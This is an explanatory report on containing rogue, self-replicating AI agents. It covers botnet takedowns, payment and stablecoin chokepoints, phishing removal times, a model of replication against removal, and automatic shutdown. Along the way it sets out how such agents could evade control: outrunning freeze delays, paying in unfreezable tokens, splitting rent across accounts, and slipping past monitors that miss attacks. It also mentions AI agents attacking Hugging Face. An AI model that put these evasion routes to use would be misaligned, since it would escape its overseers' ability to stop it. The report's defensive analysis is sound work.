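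That rate is a better measure of the contest between police and operators than the size of any single seizure. StealC's operators kept replacing servers for almost five months, and police kept finding them. Neither side has published how many servers the police missed. Network Security Magazine's *Operation Endgame Takes Down Gootloader, CastleRAT and StealC Servers* reports that some of StealC had moved to bulletproof hosting, which authorities took down in October, and that police announced no arrests in the November round.

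### What made the difference

Defenders have done best when they could close every route to the infected machines at once. Glassworm, a botnet that spread through tools for programmers, received instructions through rented servers, Google Calendar, a file-sharing network and a blockchain. TechRadar's *Adversaries are no longer just targeting products* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike, Google and the Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit that tracks malware, disrupted all four channels simultaneously on 26 May 2026. If they had left one open, the operators could have used it to tell the machines where to find new servers.

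It also helps if one company controls all of a botnet's domain names. Verisign could disable all of Waledac's, whereas Conficker C required cooperation from more than 100 countries. Arrests matter too, because people who are still free can rebuild the network. But the two arrests in the Emotet case didn't prevent its return, so police probably need to catch the people who can rebuild a network, not just some of those who work on it.

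Some botnets have no command server. In Sality, which dates from 2003, infected computers passed instructions directly to one another. The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026) reports that Sality had as many as a million machines at its peak, and that Europol had helped remove parts of it since 2017. Defenders disrupted the whole network on 31 August 2026, when it had a little over 15,000 machines.

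Each computer infected with Sality kept a list of others it could contact and checked the list every 40 minutes. According to CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026), any machine that responded correctly could join the network, because Sality never verified its identity. The defenders joined and replaced the real members on each computer's list with sinkholes. The Justice Department and European police seized domains linked to Sality as part of the same operation.

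CrowdStrike rightly concludes that such networks are not invincible, but Sality was an unusually good target. Its operator couldn't easily update the way its machines communicated, so a 20-year-old weakness remained. A network of capable agents might check its members' identities and change its methods once defenders interfered. The operation also left the malware on the infected machines.

### Agents that don't wait for orders

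Seizing a command server would damage a group of rogue agents that relied on it to share passwords, divide up work or distribute new software. If agents coordinate through public websites instead, as they did in the Hugging Face attack, the sites' owners can delete the agents' pages and close their accounts.

The larger difference is that a copy of an agent with its own model can choose its next step without orders. Millions of computers infected with Conficker did little harm because they received no orders, but such a copy could go on working, stealing or copying itself after defenders cut it off from every other copy.

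Sinkholes might be more useful for finding self-contained copies than for stopping them. If defenders seized a domain that existed only for rogue agents to contact each other, most of the machines that connected to it, apart from those of security researchers, would probably be running an agent. Defenders could give those machines' IP addresses to the hosting companies, but they would miss any copies that no longer tried to connect.

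## Cutting off money: cards, banks, exchanges and stablecoins

An agent that needs no command server still has to pay for its machines, unless it steals them or someone hosts it for free. At the rents assumed earlier, running a copy on a single GPU costs $720 to $1,440 a month. The agent has to get that money from someone and then pay whoever rents out the GPU. Banks, card companies and token issuers can interfere with both payments. Researchers have measured what happened when card companies interfered with payments to sellers who advertised through spam.

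### Who can refuse a payment

A card payment involves at least five parties, as McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues explain in *Priceless* (2012). The buyer gives a card number to the merchant, who sends it to the merchant's bank, called the acquiring bank. That bank uses the Visa or Mastercard network to ask the buyer's bank, called the issuing bank, for approval. The issuing bank can see the acquiring bank's identity and country, the category of goods the merchant sells and the amount of the purchase. If the issuing bank approves, it sets the money aside and typically transfers it about a day later.

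The issuing bank can decline the payment, the acquiring bank can close the merchant's account, and the card network can fine the acquiring bank or expel it. The networks don't need a court order for this, and in 2010 Visa and Mastercard cut off WikiLeaks without one.

Crypto payments rely on fewer companies than card or bank payments do. They are recorded on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly. A wallet is an address on the ledger and the secret key that controls it. To pay someone, the wallet's owner signs an instruction to transfer tokens, and the computers record the transfer. A program can create a wallet almost instantly without anyone's permission.

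| Step | Card | Stablecoin | Bitcoin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening an account | The bank or payment processor can refuse | Nobody can refuse | Nobody can refuse |
| Moving the money | The issuing bank or card network can refuse | The token's issuer can freeze the address | In practice, nobody can refuse |
| Changing it into ordinary money | Not needed | An exchange can refuse | An exchange can refuse |
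| Spending it on computing power | The provider can refuse | The provider can refuse | The provider can refuse |

### Three banks behind most of the spam

The case for attacking payments comes largely from *Click Trajectories*, a 2011 study of spam in which Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues asked which of a spammer's suppliers would be hardest to replace. Between August and October 2010 they collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam. They visited the sites, which sold medicines, fake luxury goods and pirated software, and identified the businesses that ran them. These businesses, called affiliate programs, supplied the goods, took the payments and paid the spammers a commission.

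The researchers then placed more than 100 orders and, for 76 of them, identified the bank that received the money. There were only 13 such banks, and three of them handled payments for over 95 percent of the spam-advertised goods. Because the researchers didn't buy from every site, they assumed that all of a program's sites used the same bank. Their purchases turned up only two exceptions.

Other suppliers were concentrated too, with one Russian registrar having sold almost 40 percent of the domain names. But a spammer could buy a new name for under a dollar and find new hosting on demand, whereas a merchant account took days or weeks to replace. The researchers found no middlemen, even among those who specialised in risky merchants, who would open an account in less than five days. They saw only one new bank in another four months of buying.

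Levchenko and colleagues doubted that anyone could persuade the acquiring banks to drop these sellers quickly, since the sales may have been legal in those banks' countries. They proposed that US issuing banks refuse certain kinds of payment to blacklisted acquiring banks. A few test purchases would keep the blacklist current, and the issuing banks could update it faster than the sellers could find new banks.

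### What happened when the accounts closed

Trademark owners and card companies tried a different method, complaining about one merchant account at a time. The card networks' contracts forbid merchants to sell goods that are illegal in the buyer's country. According to Krebs on Security (2012), a network that receives a complaint warns the acquiring bank, which faces escalating fines unless it contests the complaint or deals with the merchant.

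McCoy's team, several of whom had worked on *Click Trajectories*, followed 25 programs selling medicines and 15 selling pirated software for about two years. The team attempted 676 orders, of which 429 succeeded, and also obtained records of about 170 complaints. In all but a handful of cases, the account in a complaint disappeared within 30 days. The table uses the team's next purchase from the same program after an account went out of use.

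| Next purchase | No complaint (185 accounts) | After a complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| Never succeeded | 18% | 21% |

The complaints evidently made programs change banks, but the overall figures provide little evidence that they put programs out of business. Among sellers of medicines, purchases stopped after 13 percent of the accounts with complaints and 18 percent of those without. For software, the figures were 38 and 18 percent, though the 38 percent represents only six of 16 accounts. Changing banks was still expensive, because acquiring banks commonly withhold 10 percent of a risky merchant's revenue for three to six months. A program that lost its account could forfeit more than $1 million.

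McCoy and colleagues think the software campaign worked better because one large manufacturer targeted every program and then each new account. No bank would want a customer certain to bring another complaint. Several programs closed, and a participant in a Russian-language forum wrote that "the sun is setting on the OEM era", using the trade's name for pirated software.

The surviving programs adapted in several ways:

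- Some screened their customers to keep out investigators. They telephoned buyers or demanded identity documents, which also drove away real customers. One spammer reported that only about 10 percent of his orders were going through.
- Two software programs stopped selling the complaining manufacturer's products and kept their bank accounts, because only a trademark's owner could complain about it.
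- Many sellers of medicines disguised what they sold. In 2010 nearly 90 percent of their payments carried the correct category code. By mid-2012 the wrong code appeared on almost 70 percent.
- A few sent payments through unrelated businesses, including a Spanish car rental agency.

Investigators have had to keep up with the screening. McCoy (2016) describes payment processors that shared blacklists of suspected test buyers with one another.

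Some sellers tried Bitcoin and other alternatives to cards, apparently without success, partly because customers wouldn't switch. *Undermining Cybercrime* (Pandey, Brunt and McCoy, 2017) draws on the leaked database of vDOS, a business that attacked websites for paying customers. After researchers and police disrupted vDOS's access to PayPal, it turned to Bitcoin, but customers who had paid through regulated services were unlikely to do the same.

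A rogue agent would be less exposed to this kind of pressure. The spam programs needed thousands of ordinary consumers, most of whom could pay only by card. An agent could cover its rent with one or two business clients willing to pay in stablecoins. If it sold legitimate programming work, trademark owners would have no grounds to complain. The agent would be more vulnerable if it sold to the general public, because it would need a merchant account and probably a person to open it.

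### Freezing a stablecoin

The two largest stablecoins are USDT, issued by Tether, and USDC, issued by Circle. Each is a program on a blockchain that keeps a list of addresses and their balances. The program also keeps a list of blocked addresses and checks it before every transfer. To freeze an address, the issuer adds it to the blocked list. The owner then can't move the tokens, even with the key. Tether can also destroy frozen tokens and issue replacements to someone else, such as the victim of a theft.

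US law now requires stablecoin issuers to have this ability. President Trump signed the GENIUS Act, the first US federal law on stablecoins, on 18 July 2025, according to Paul Hastings' *The GENIUS Act*. The law takes effect no later than 18 January 2027. *GENIUS Act Summary* (2025) explains that issuers must be technically able to carry out any lawful order to seize, freeze, burn (destroy) or block the transfer of their tokens. They also count as financial institutions under the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering, so they must check their own customers.

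The definition in U.S. Congress' *119th Congress Public Law 27* covers final and valid orders from a court or an authorized federal agency. Each order must specify the tokens or accounts "with reasonable particularity". A judge therefore couldn't order Circle to freeze whatever belongs to rogue agents unless somebody had first found the addresses.

The act doesn't require identity checks on everyone who holds a stablecoin. According to Mondaq's *Federal Stablecoin Legislation Poised to Implement Comprehensive Regulatory Framework for Payment Stablecoins*, the act doesn't apply to direct transfers between two individuals acting for themselves, for lawful purposes and without an intermediary. An AI agent isn't an individual in this sense, but an ordinary transfer doesn't show whether a person or a program signed it.

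Stablecoin issuers already freeze a lot of money. FXStreet's *Tether aids US law enforcement in freezing $344M in USDT* (2026) reports that Tether had frozen a total of $4.4 billion by April 2026. The $344 million in the headline was at two addresses, and was nearly twice the $182 million that Tether froze in January in wallets linked to Venezuela's state oil company. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026) describes the January freeze as Tether's largest up to then.

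The pace of freezes is increasing. Tether froze about $1.26 billion at 4,163 addresses in 2025, according to Unlock Blockchain, which cites the security firm BlockSec. EMM Legal's *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?*, published in 2026, says Tether froze over $2.24 billion at 4,858 addresses in the preceding 12 months and has unblocked only 3.6 percent of the addresses it has ever blocked. Circle seems to freeze much less. ForkLog reports that the analytics firm Elliptic counted about 5,700 blocked wallets across all issuers by the end of 2025. They held around $2.5 billion, and about three-quarters of them contained USDT. These totals don't agree, probably because they cover different blockchains and treat destroyed tokens differently.

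Some owners move their money before their addresses are frozen. *Ordering Power is Sanctioning Power* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) examined USDT and USDC on the Ethereum blockchain from November 2017 to August 2025. At least 7.3 percent of the frozen USDT addresses and 18.7 percent of the frozen USDC addresses were already empty when the freeze took effect. Some of those owners had probably moved the money long before, for unrelated reasons.

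AMLBot's *Tether Freeze Gap Becomes Laundering Loophole for Criminals* examines the delay between the start of a freeze and the moment it takes effect, which was 44 minutes in one example. AMLBot, which sells compliance services, found that owners had moved over $78 million out of addresses during such delays. That is less than 2 percent of the total Tether says it has frozen, so the delay matters much more to an owner who is watching for it than to the system as a whole. A rogue agent could well be such an owner, since a program can monitor a public ledger all day.

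The full delay is longer than either study could measure, because it includes steps that don't appear on the blockchain. Police have to notice the address, work out whose it is and ask the issuer to act, and the issuer has to decide whether to do so.

### Tokens that nobody can freeze

Bitcoin has no issuer and no list of blocked addresses. One of the computers that add transactions to the ledger might refuse a payment, but another will probably accept it. The ledger is public, so investigators can often follow stolen coins and alert an exchange when the coins reach it. Privacy coins such as Monero hide the sender, the recipient and the amount, which makes tracing much harder. Many large exchanges refuse to trade them for this reason.

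Control then depends on whoever accepts the coins. Most suppliers of computing power want ordinary money, so the agent needs an exchange to convert its coins, and a regulated exchange will ask for identification. If a supplier accepts bitcoin directly, the agent can skip the exchange. But the supplier has to pay for electricity and staff, so it will probably need to convert the coins itself. Its exchange could ask where they came from, and the supplier could answer honestly without revealing anything about the agent.

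Garantex, a Russian exchange, is a good test of how much it helps to close an exchange that serves criminals. The US Treasury sanctioned it in April 2022, which barred Americans from dealing with it, but it stayed in business for almost three more years. According to the Justice Department, it changed its wallet addresses daily to make them harder for American exchanges to recognize and block. It had processed at least $96 billion in crypto transactions since 2019.

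In March 2025, US, German and Finnish authorities seized Garantex's domain names and servers, and the US froze more than $26 million. Tether separately blocked wallets that Garantex said held about $28 million in USDT. Garantex suspended all its services, and Indian police arrested one of its alleged administrators within a week.

The business soon reappeared as Grinex, an exchange registered in Kyrgyzstan. The Treasury says Garantex's employees created Grinex and Garantex moved its customers and their deposits there. Customers whose money the authorities had frozen could recover it in A7A5, a stablecoin tied to the rouble. By the time the Treasury sanctioned Grinex in August 2025, the exchange had handled billions of dollars in transactions.

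The closure therefore cost Garantex's owners money but interrupted the service only briefly. Garantex had relied on USDT, whose issuer cooperates with American police. A7A5's issuer was a Kyrgyz company with ties to a sanctioned Russian bank, so a request from the same police would probably have failed. An agent paid in A7A5 would have to find a GPU supplier that takes it, or an exchange that will swap it for something more widely accepted. That limits its usefulness, though Grinex's volume suggests that many people were willing to trade it.

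### Payment systems built for agents

Companies have started to build payment systems for AI agents, and these systems vary in how closely they tie an agent to a person.

x402, which the crypto exchange Coinbase introduced in 2025, ties it least. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) describes how it works. A program asks a server for something, such as a piece of data. The server replies that payment is required and states its terms. The program then repeats the request with a signed payment attached. In practice it pays in USDC, and on the blockchain the payment looks the same as any other USDC transfer of that type. The program needs a wallet with money in it but no name or bank account. Circle can freeze the wallet, and a seller can demand identification separately, but nothing in x402 itself requires it.

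With Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), the merchant receives the order along with a mandate, a signed record of what the user has authorized the agent to buy. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay build on the card system, so there is normally a cardholder whose bank has checked their identity.

| System | Who stands behind the agent | Who can cut it off |
|---|---|---|
| x402 | Possibly nobody | Circle, or the seller |
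| AP2 | A user who signed a mandate; how well anyone has checked that user depends on the payment method | The user, the payment provider or the merchant |
| Visa and Mastercard schemes | A cardholder known to a bank | The cardholder, the bank or the card network |

The stricter systems work well for agents whose owners want to control them. A rogue agent can avoid these systems, because shops still accept ordinary card payments and a capable agent can fill in a payment form. It would still need a card whose holder was helping it or hadn't noticed the card was being used.

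Spending limits can contain an agent that belongs to someone. Xiang, Perešíni and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBank*, propose a bank that runs as a program on a blockchain. An owner gives an agent permission to spend up to a fixed amount in each period, such as a day. If someone takes over the agent, the most they can spend before the owner cancels the permission is

allowance per period × (number of periods, rounded up, + 1),

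or the whole balance if that is smaller. The extra period is there because the takeover may begin partway through one. With a limit of $50 a day and an owner who cancels after ten days, the loss is at most $550.

The same limit would not stop an agent that its owner had forgotten about. At $50 a day, the agent could still spend $1,500 a month, enough to rent a GPU until the balance ran out. An expiry date would be more useful against that agent, and AgentBank's permissions have one. But the prototype treats whoever controls an account as its owner, so an agent with its own account could set its own limits. Pooling also makes freezing less precise, because Circle would see only the bank's address on the ledger and would have to freeze every customer's money to freeze one customer's.

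Nobody knows how much real business these systems carry. x402's figures are public because its payments are on a blockchain. Xiang and colleagues cite 136.7 million payments in 280 days on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase created, and say that most were fictitious or internal to one operator. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (2026), the source of that finding, grouped addresses funded by the same source and checked whether each payment reached anyone outside the payer's group. It counted a payment as fictitious or internal only if the records proved it, and put unclear cases in a separate category, so genuine demand may be even lower than the remaining payments suggest.

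Even the inflated total, about 490,000 payments a day, is small compared with what a large population of agents would need. If an agent earned one cent per payment after costs (an assumed figure), it would need 2,400 to 4,800 payments a day to rent one GPU. A thousand such agents would need 2.4 to 4.8 million a day, or five to ten times the recorded total. One agent could perhaps cover its GPU rent through x402 today, but a thousand would have to earn most of their income elsewhere.

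### Which payments are worth blocking

Levchenko and colleagues measured the damage from losing a supplier as the cost of replacing it plus the income lost in the meantime. By that measure, freezing a small agent's wallet does little damage, because the agent can create another immediately and loses only the money in the old one. If the wallet held a month's rent, an agent that can earn $10 an hour would need 72 to 144 hours to replace it, out of the 720 in a month. An agent that has paid its provider in advance can keep running while it earns the money back.

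Issuers are also used to much larger sums. EMM Legal's figures imply an average of about $460,000 per frozen address, enough to rent one GPU for 27 to 53 years. A few huge freezes raise that average, so many of the wallets must hold far less. Still, police with few investigators are unlikely to spend much time on a wallet containing $1,000.

Income from crime is the easiest to cut off, because victims can often identify the account or address they paid. Income from ordinary work may pass through a freelance platform or a bank that checks identities, though someone could let the agent use their identity, as they could for a cloud account.

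Rent is the more promising target because the agent has to pay it every month, and to a much smaller group of businesses than the agent's possible customers. Experience with spam suggests pressuring the businesses that serve unidentified customers, since closing one customer's account at a time is slow. Card networks could require companies that rent out GPUs to check who their customers are, just as Visa in 2011 tightened its rules for banks that served online pharmacies. Stablecoin issuers could make similar demands of the companies that redeem large amounts with them. No network or major issuer appears to have done this for GPU rental. Such checks would also harm honest customers who have good reasons to pay anonymously.

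Payment controls should therefore work better against a large group of agents than against a single copy. To avoid attention, a thousand copies would have to split their rent among many accounts, clients and helpers, any of which could expose part of the group.

None of this affects an agent that steals its computing power, because it has no rent to pay. Blocking payments could hurt the service that resold stolen access to AI models, because it depended on subscribers, but an agent that used the stolen access itself would have no subscribers.

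## Whether takedowns can outpace replication

Removing one copy of an agent achieves little if it has already made two more. Whether a group of agents grows or shrinks depends on two averages: how long a copy runs before someone removes it (survival time) and how long a running copy takes to start another (replication time). Palisade's agents took 30 to 60 minutes per copy on machines prepared for them. Nobody has measured how long a rogue agent would survive while people tried to remove it. The closest substitute is research on phishing sites, which are fake websites that trick people into giving up passwords. Criminals put up new ones every day and banks pay to have them removed, so researchers have timed many thousands of removals.

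### Five steps, each with its own delay

Many phishing pages load images from the real site they imitate, so the imitated company can see victims arriving. *Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) used this to record 4.8 million victim visits over a year at one heavily targeted financial company. The average attack lasted 21 hours from the first victim's visit to the last. Anti-phishing organisations detected it after about nine hours, and browser warnings took another seven to reach their full effect. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) gives a median of 16.3 days from the criminals' purchase of a domain to its detection, though some of those domains probably sat unused at first. Mandiant reports a median of 10 days to detect intruders inside companies.

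*Attribution.* Defenders then have to work out which account or machine is responsible and who supplies it. Few measurements of this step exist. After its alert of 19 July, OpenAI took about a day to realize that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face.

OpenAI now gives its responders 30 minutes to show that an alert is false, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. If they can't, they must pause the activity. A quick decision can still be wrong, as OpenAI's was in June when it let the hacking test continue.

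Before a supplier can cut off a rogue agent, someone has to tell the supplier about it. Research reported by CircleID (2008) found that phishing sites lasted about five days longer when the company hired to remove them didn't know about them, and two days longer when it learned of them late.

A cloud provider can stop a machine within moments of deciding to do so. A suspended domain name may keep working for most of a day, because internet providers store recent lookups. NiceNIC (2026), a registrar, reports an average response time of 2.0 days for April 2026, but that figure is unaudited and probably includes the time spent deciding whether to act. DNSRF, which tracks domain name abuse, found that registries and registrars dealt with fewer than 80 percent of reports within 24 hours.

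Large cloud providers don't appear to publish comparable figures. Even for domain names, *Measuring & Attributing Disruption* (2026) listed median removal times among the figures that its publisher, NetBeacon Institute, still planned to release. Removal times are hard to measure partly because an error page may mean that the host has closed the account, or only that the site blocks visitors from the tester's country.

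### Removal is fast when someone wants it

For *Examining the Impact of Website Take-down on Phishing* (2007), Moore and Clayton checked reported sites twice an hour for eight weeks. The 1,695 ordinary phishing sites stayed up for 62 hours on average, but half were gone within 20 hours and one lasted over 17 weeks. These figures leave out sites that disappeared before the first check, so the true average was lower.

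Moore and Clayton (2008) compared phishing with other kinds of illegal site in *The Impact of Incentives on Notice and Take-down*. The table shows their figures. Its first two rows cover sites on free web hosting that imitated two well-known brands, both owned by one company.

| Type of site | Who was trying to remove it | Mean lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing sites the company knew about | The company | 4.3 hours |
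| Phishing sites the company had missed | Apparently nobody | 115 hours |
| Fake escrow services | Volunteers | 222 hours |
| Sites recruiting people to launder money | Volunteers, as a lower priority | 308 hours |
| Child sexual abuse images | Hotlines and police, country by country | 719 hours |
| Illegal pharmacies | Apparently nobody | 1,371 hours |

The images of child abuse were illegal almost everywhere but stayed up for a month on average. The Internet Watch Foundation, the British hotline that supplied the data, said it wasn't authorized to send removal notices abroad. It passed reports to foreign police or hotlines, which had other priorities and limited budgets. Banks and their contractors wrote directly to the hosting company, whatever country it was in.

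The pharmacies used a technique called fast-flux, which spreads a site across hijacked machines and changes its IP addresses every few minutes. Phishing sites using the same technique lasted only 96 hours. Moore and Clayton concluded that the motivation of whoever wants a site removed matters more than the law or the criminals' technical defences.

A more recent experiment suggests that the threat of legal liability can make a host much more likely to remove content. For *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024), researchers posted AI-generated nude images of invented people on X. They reported some as copyright violations and others under X's own rules against non-consensual nudity. X removed all 25 images reported under copyright law within 25 hours, but none of the others in over three weeks (Iyer, 2024). A host that ignores a valid copyright notice can become liable for the infringement.

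The best recent figures come from *7 Days Later* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025), which checked 286,237 phishing addresses every half hour for five months. The sites lasted 54 hours on average after detection, with a median of 5.5 hours. The median is much lower than in 2007, but the mean has hardly changed. The two studies collected their data differently, so the comparison is rough, but defenders seem to have become faster at removing the easy sites without making much progress on the difficult ones.

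Banks would try to remove a rogue agent that stole from their customers, but they would have less reason to pursue one that quietly did paid work, as with the pharmacies.

### How many successors each copy leaves

Suppose a copy survives for L hours on average and takes T hours to make each new copy. Over its life it makes an average of L/T new copies. The population grows if that ratio is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1.

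Oest and colleagues found that the average phishing attack lasts 21 hours. This figure is only a stand-in for L, the time until a copy is removed, because they measured from the first victim's visit to the last. If L is 21 hours and T, the time the agent needs to find a usable machine and install itself there, is 45 minutes, each copy leaves an average of 28 successors. If T is 48 hours, the average is 0.44.

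Each copy produces 1/T new copies an hour and has a 1/L chance of being removed in that hour, so the population grows at a rate of 1/T − 1/L per hour. If T is 45 minutes, the population doubles about every 32 minutes. If T is 48 hours, it halves every 26 hours, and 1,000 copies would fall to about one in 11 days.

The next table gives the number of successors for several of the survival times above.

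| Average survival time | T = 45 minutes | T = 12 hours | T = 48 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 hours (phishing site known to the company) | 5.7 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| 21 hours (length of a phishing attack) | 28 | 1.8 | 0.44 |
| 54 hours (phishing sites in the 2025 study) | 72 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 1,371 hours (illegal pharmacy) | 1,828 | 114 | 29 |

If agents could copy themselves every 45 minutes outside the laboratory, even the fastest removals in the table would be too slow. If copying took 48 hours, defenders could spend almost two days on each removal and still outpace replication. But even at that slower rate, the agents would spread widely if nobody was trying to remove them.

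The model makes several assumptions:

- L and T are the same for every copy and stay constant. Real agents would adapt, and so would defenders.
- A copy starts reproducing as soon as it is running and continues at a steady rate.
- There are always more machines to take. At one doubling every 32 minutes, a single copy would become a million in about 11 hours, so it would soon run out of poorly defended GPU servers and T would rise.
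- Removing one copy neither helps defenders find the others nor warns the others to move.
- Nobody releases new copies, and a machine that defenders have cleaned stays clean. In practice, Moore and Clayton found that criminals broke back into about 22 percent of hijacked phishing machines within 24 weeks.

The mean survival time determines whether the population grows, so a few long-lived copies can sustain it even if defenders remove most copies quickly. If T, the time a copy takes to make another, is 12 hours, then with the lifetimes Lee and colleagues found, at least half the copies would disappear before replacing themselves, but the average copy would still leave 4.5 successors.

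Finding more copies of a rogue agent can help more than removing known copies faster. In Moore and Clayton's sample of 395 phishing sites on free hosting, the company removing the sites knew of 240 and had missed 155. The average site lasted 47.6 hours. If the company had instantly removed every site it knew of, the average would have fallen only to 45 hours. If it had instead learned of half the missed sites and removed them at its usual speed, the average would have fallen to 26 hours.

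### Making each new copy take longer

Refusing to supply an agent can shorten a copy's life, and it also makes the next copy harder to get. The second effect may be more useful, because each hour added to T gives defenders another hour to remove the average copy.

T includes failed attempts. If an attempt takes 45 minutes and one in 20 succeeds, a new copy takes 15 hours on average. Owners who patch exposed servers make more attempts fail, which slows replication even if they never find an agent.

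T also includes the time needed to earn money. The agent in the earlier example earns $10 an hour and pays $1 to $2 an hour for its own GPU. If suppliers bill by the hour, it can afford a second GPU almost immediately. If they require a month's rent in advance, it has to save $720 to $1,440 out of the $8 to $9 an hour it has left, which takes 80 to 180 hours. The same rule would also hurt honest customers with little cash.

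A spending limit of $50 a day lets an agent keep running but stops it from renting more than one or two GPUs on the same account, so it has to open or steal another account to keep growing. The low GPU quotas that cloud providers give new customers have the same effect.

Domain names provide some evidence that obstacles at sign-up matter more than fast removal. In *INFERMAL*, Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues (2025) compared the registrars and domain endings that criminals chose when registering about 28,000 phishing domains. Restrictions on who could register were associated with 63 percent fewer malicious domains. Registrars that let programs register domains or open accounts had 401 percent more, and each dollar off the price was associated with 49 percent more. Removal times made little difference, probably because a phishing site can pay for itself within hours.

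But these are correlations, and they mostly show where criminals register domains, not how many they register in total. When the registry for China's .cn raised its minimum price from about 15 cents to $10 and tightened its requirements, spammers moved to other domain endings. If one GPU supplier checks its customers, agents may likewise move to a competitor. T rises for the agents only if enough other suppliers also check their customers, or if those that don't are expensive, slow or hard to find.

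### Removing copies one at a time or all at once

If each of 1,000 copies makes another every 48 hours, defenders have to remove 500 a day to keep the number steady. If each makes another every 45 minutes, they have to remove 32,000 a day. For comparison, police removed about five StealC servers a week between June and November 2026. Removing copies one by one is therefore most promising while there are few of them.

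Moore and Clayton's 2007 study shows how a well-organised opponent can survive takedowns. The rock-phish gang ran many fake bank sites through a shared pool of hijacked machines. When internet providers removed machines, the gang quickly added others. Removals and additions on the same day were strongly correlated (0.74, where 1 is a perfect correlation). The number of domains that registrars suspended on a given day was almost uncorrelated with the number of machines removed (0.14), which suggests that registrars and internet providers weren't coordinating. The gang's sites failed completely only once in eight weeks.

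Simultaneous removal avoids this, because no copy has time to replace the others or react to their loss. Defenders used this approach when they cut all four of Glassworm's command channels at once. But defenders first have to find the copies, which may keep multiplying during the search.

Suppose there are 1,000 copies and the population doubles every two days. Defenders can find 90 percent of the copies after one day of searching and 99 percent after five. If they act after one day, there are about 1,400 copies and they miss about 140. If they wait until the fifth day, there are about 5,700 but they miss only 57. If the population doubles every day instead, acting early leaves 200 copies and waiting leaves 320. Waiting makes sense only while the share that defenders would miss is falling faster than the population is growing. Defenders also have to count the harm the agents do during the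 wait. In the two-day case, the 57 survivors would grow back to 1,000 in about eight days unless defenders had also closed the route they used to spread.

Defenders can estimate how many copies they haven't found by comparing two independent lists. Moore and Clayton did this in 2008 for a group of sites recruiting money launderers. Public reports listed 18 sites, and spam emails led to 44. Fourteen sites were on both lists, so the reports had caught 14 of the 44 sites found through spam. If they had caught the same share of all the sites, there were about 57 in total (18 × 44 ÷ 14). The two lists together contained 48, so about nine were on neither list. The estimate is too low if both lists tend to miss the same sites. With rogue agents, this could happen if some copies were much better at hiding than others.

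Automatically mapping a campaign's sites could make takedowns faster. *PhishLumos* (2025) describes a system of AI agents that starts with one phishing address and searches for others in the same campaign, taking about a minute per address. In the median case, it found every address already known to belong to the campaign. It also found 77,391 new addresses, and at least one of 90 security services later flagged 80.5 percent of them as malicious. None of the services flagged the other 15,000 or so, and some of those were probably innocent. The method depends on sites in the same campaign sharing features, which copies of a rogue agent might be able to vary.

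### Shutdown rules set in advance

People can decide beforehand what should trigger a shutdown and let software carry it out. A provider could, for example, revoke any key that appears in public, or disconnect a machine when the developer of a stolen model confirms that the machine is running it.

According to Axios, OpenAI's goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", which would not have to wait for a person. In its current system, an AI monitor reads the agents' written reasoning and raises alerts for staff to review. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before its agents broke into Hugging Face.

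An automatic shutdown can act only on what the monitor detects. In Anthropic's tests of its own monitoring, the system missed 20 of 40 simulated attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight in all ten. If monitors missed copies of an agent as often, removing the detected copies instantly would still leave the rest to multiply.

These systems also work only where the operator controls what the agent is using. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks an agent's credentials, which would not stop a copy running its own weights on a machine outside the customer's control. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed in 2024 that advanced chips should stop working without a valid authorization. That would limit how long a copy could survive if the issuer refused to renew the authorization. Countries with access to the chips would still have to coordinate,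 and the mechanism would have to withstand attempts to bypass it.

Human approval is more likely to be the slow step when agents copy themselves quickly. A 30-minute review uses two-thirds of the defenders' deadline if a new copy takes 45 minutes, but only 1 percent if it takes 48 hours, which leaves little reason to skip the review. Automatic action makes the most sense when copying is fast, the evidence is clear and the provider can easily reverse a mistake, for instance by disconnecting a machine but keeping its disk. Even then, some customers will need their service restored. NiceNIC restored 350 of the 8,160 domains it paused in April 2026, though some owners may have got theirs back by fixing a real problem.

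People handled the takedown requests, yet the phishing sites the company knew about came down in about four hours on average, so approval wasn't the main delay for most of them. Anyone who looks at a fake bank page can see that it's fake, but a rented GPU running a language model isn't obviously being misused. A reviewer could spend days waiting for evidence, and removing the reviewer wouldn't bring it any sooner.

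The other long delays came from poor coordination. Competing removal companies did not share their lists of phishing sites, so a site could stay up for days after one of them had found it. PhishLumos identified campaigns a median of eight days before analysts at Japan's computer emergency centre confirmed the sites, which suggests that getting from detection to confirmation faster would save far more time than speeding up the final decision.

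AI developers and GPU suppliers could agree in advance whose warnings to trust and which warnings should trigger an automatic suspension. When a developer recognizes its own stolen model, that could cut the time for attribution, decision and request from days to minutes. It would not help with a host that refuses to act without a court order from its own country, which can take months to get.

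## Foreign legal process and safe havens

When a host insists on an order from its own country's courts, the delay depends on whether the victim or the police want it to preserve data, hand data over, suspend a service or give up a machine. The times in the table are approximate.

| Request | Can a willing provider do it alone? | If the provider refuses | Time across a border |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve data, so that nobody can delete it | Yes | Police ask their foreign counterparts through a treaty | Hours to days |
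| Hand over data | Often for account records, rarely for the contents of messages or disks | A court or prosecutor in the provider's country, unless a newer agreement applies | Hours to a year |
| Suspend a service | Yes, under its own terms | A court or regulator in the provider's country | Minutes if willing, otherwise months or never |
| Seize a machine | Only if it owns the machine, and most owners would want a warrant | Police where the machine stands, usually with a judge's approval | Days to months |

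Only the last two stop an agent, and suspension needs no court if the provider is willing. A German bank can email a Canadian hosting company, which can close the account the same day for breaking its terms. Defenders need a foreign court mainly when the host refuses, or when they need its records to find other copies of the agent.

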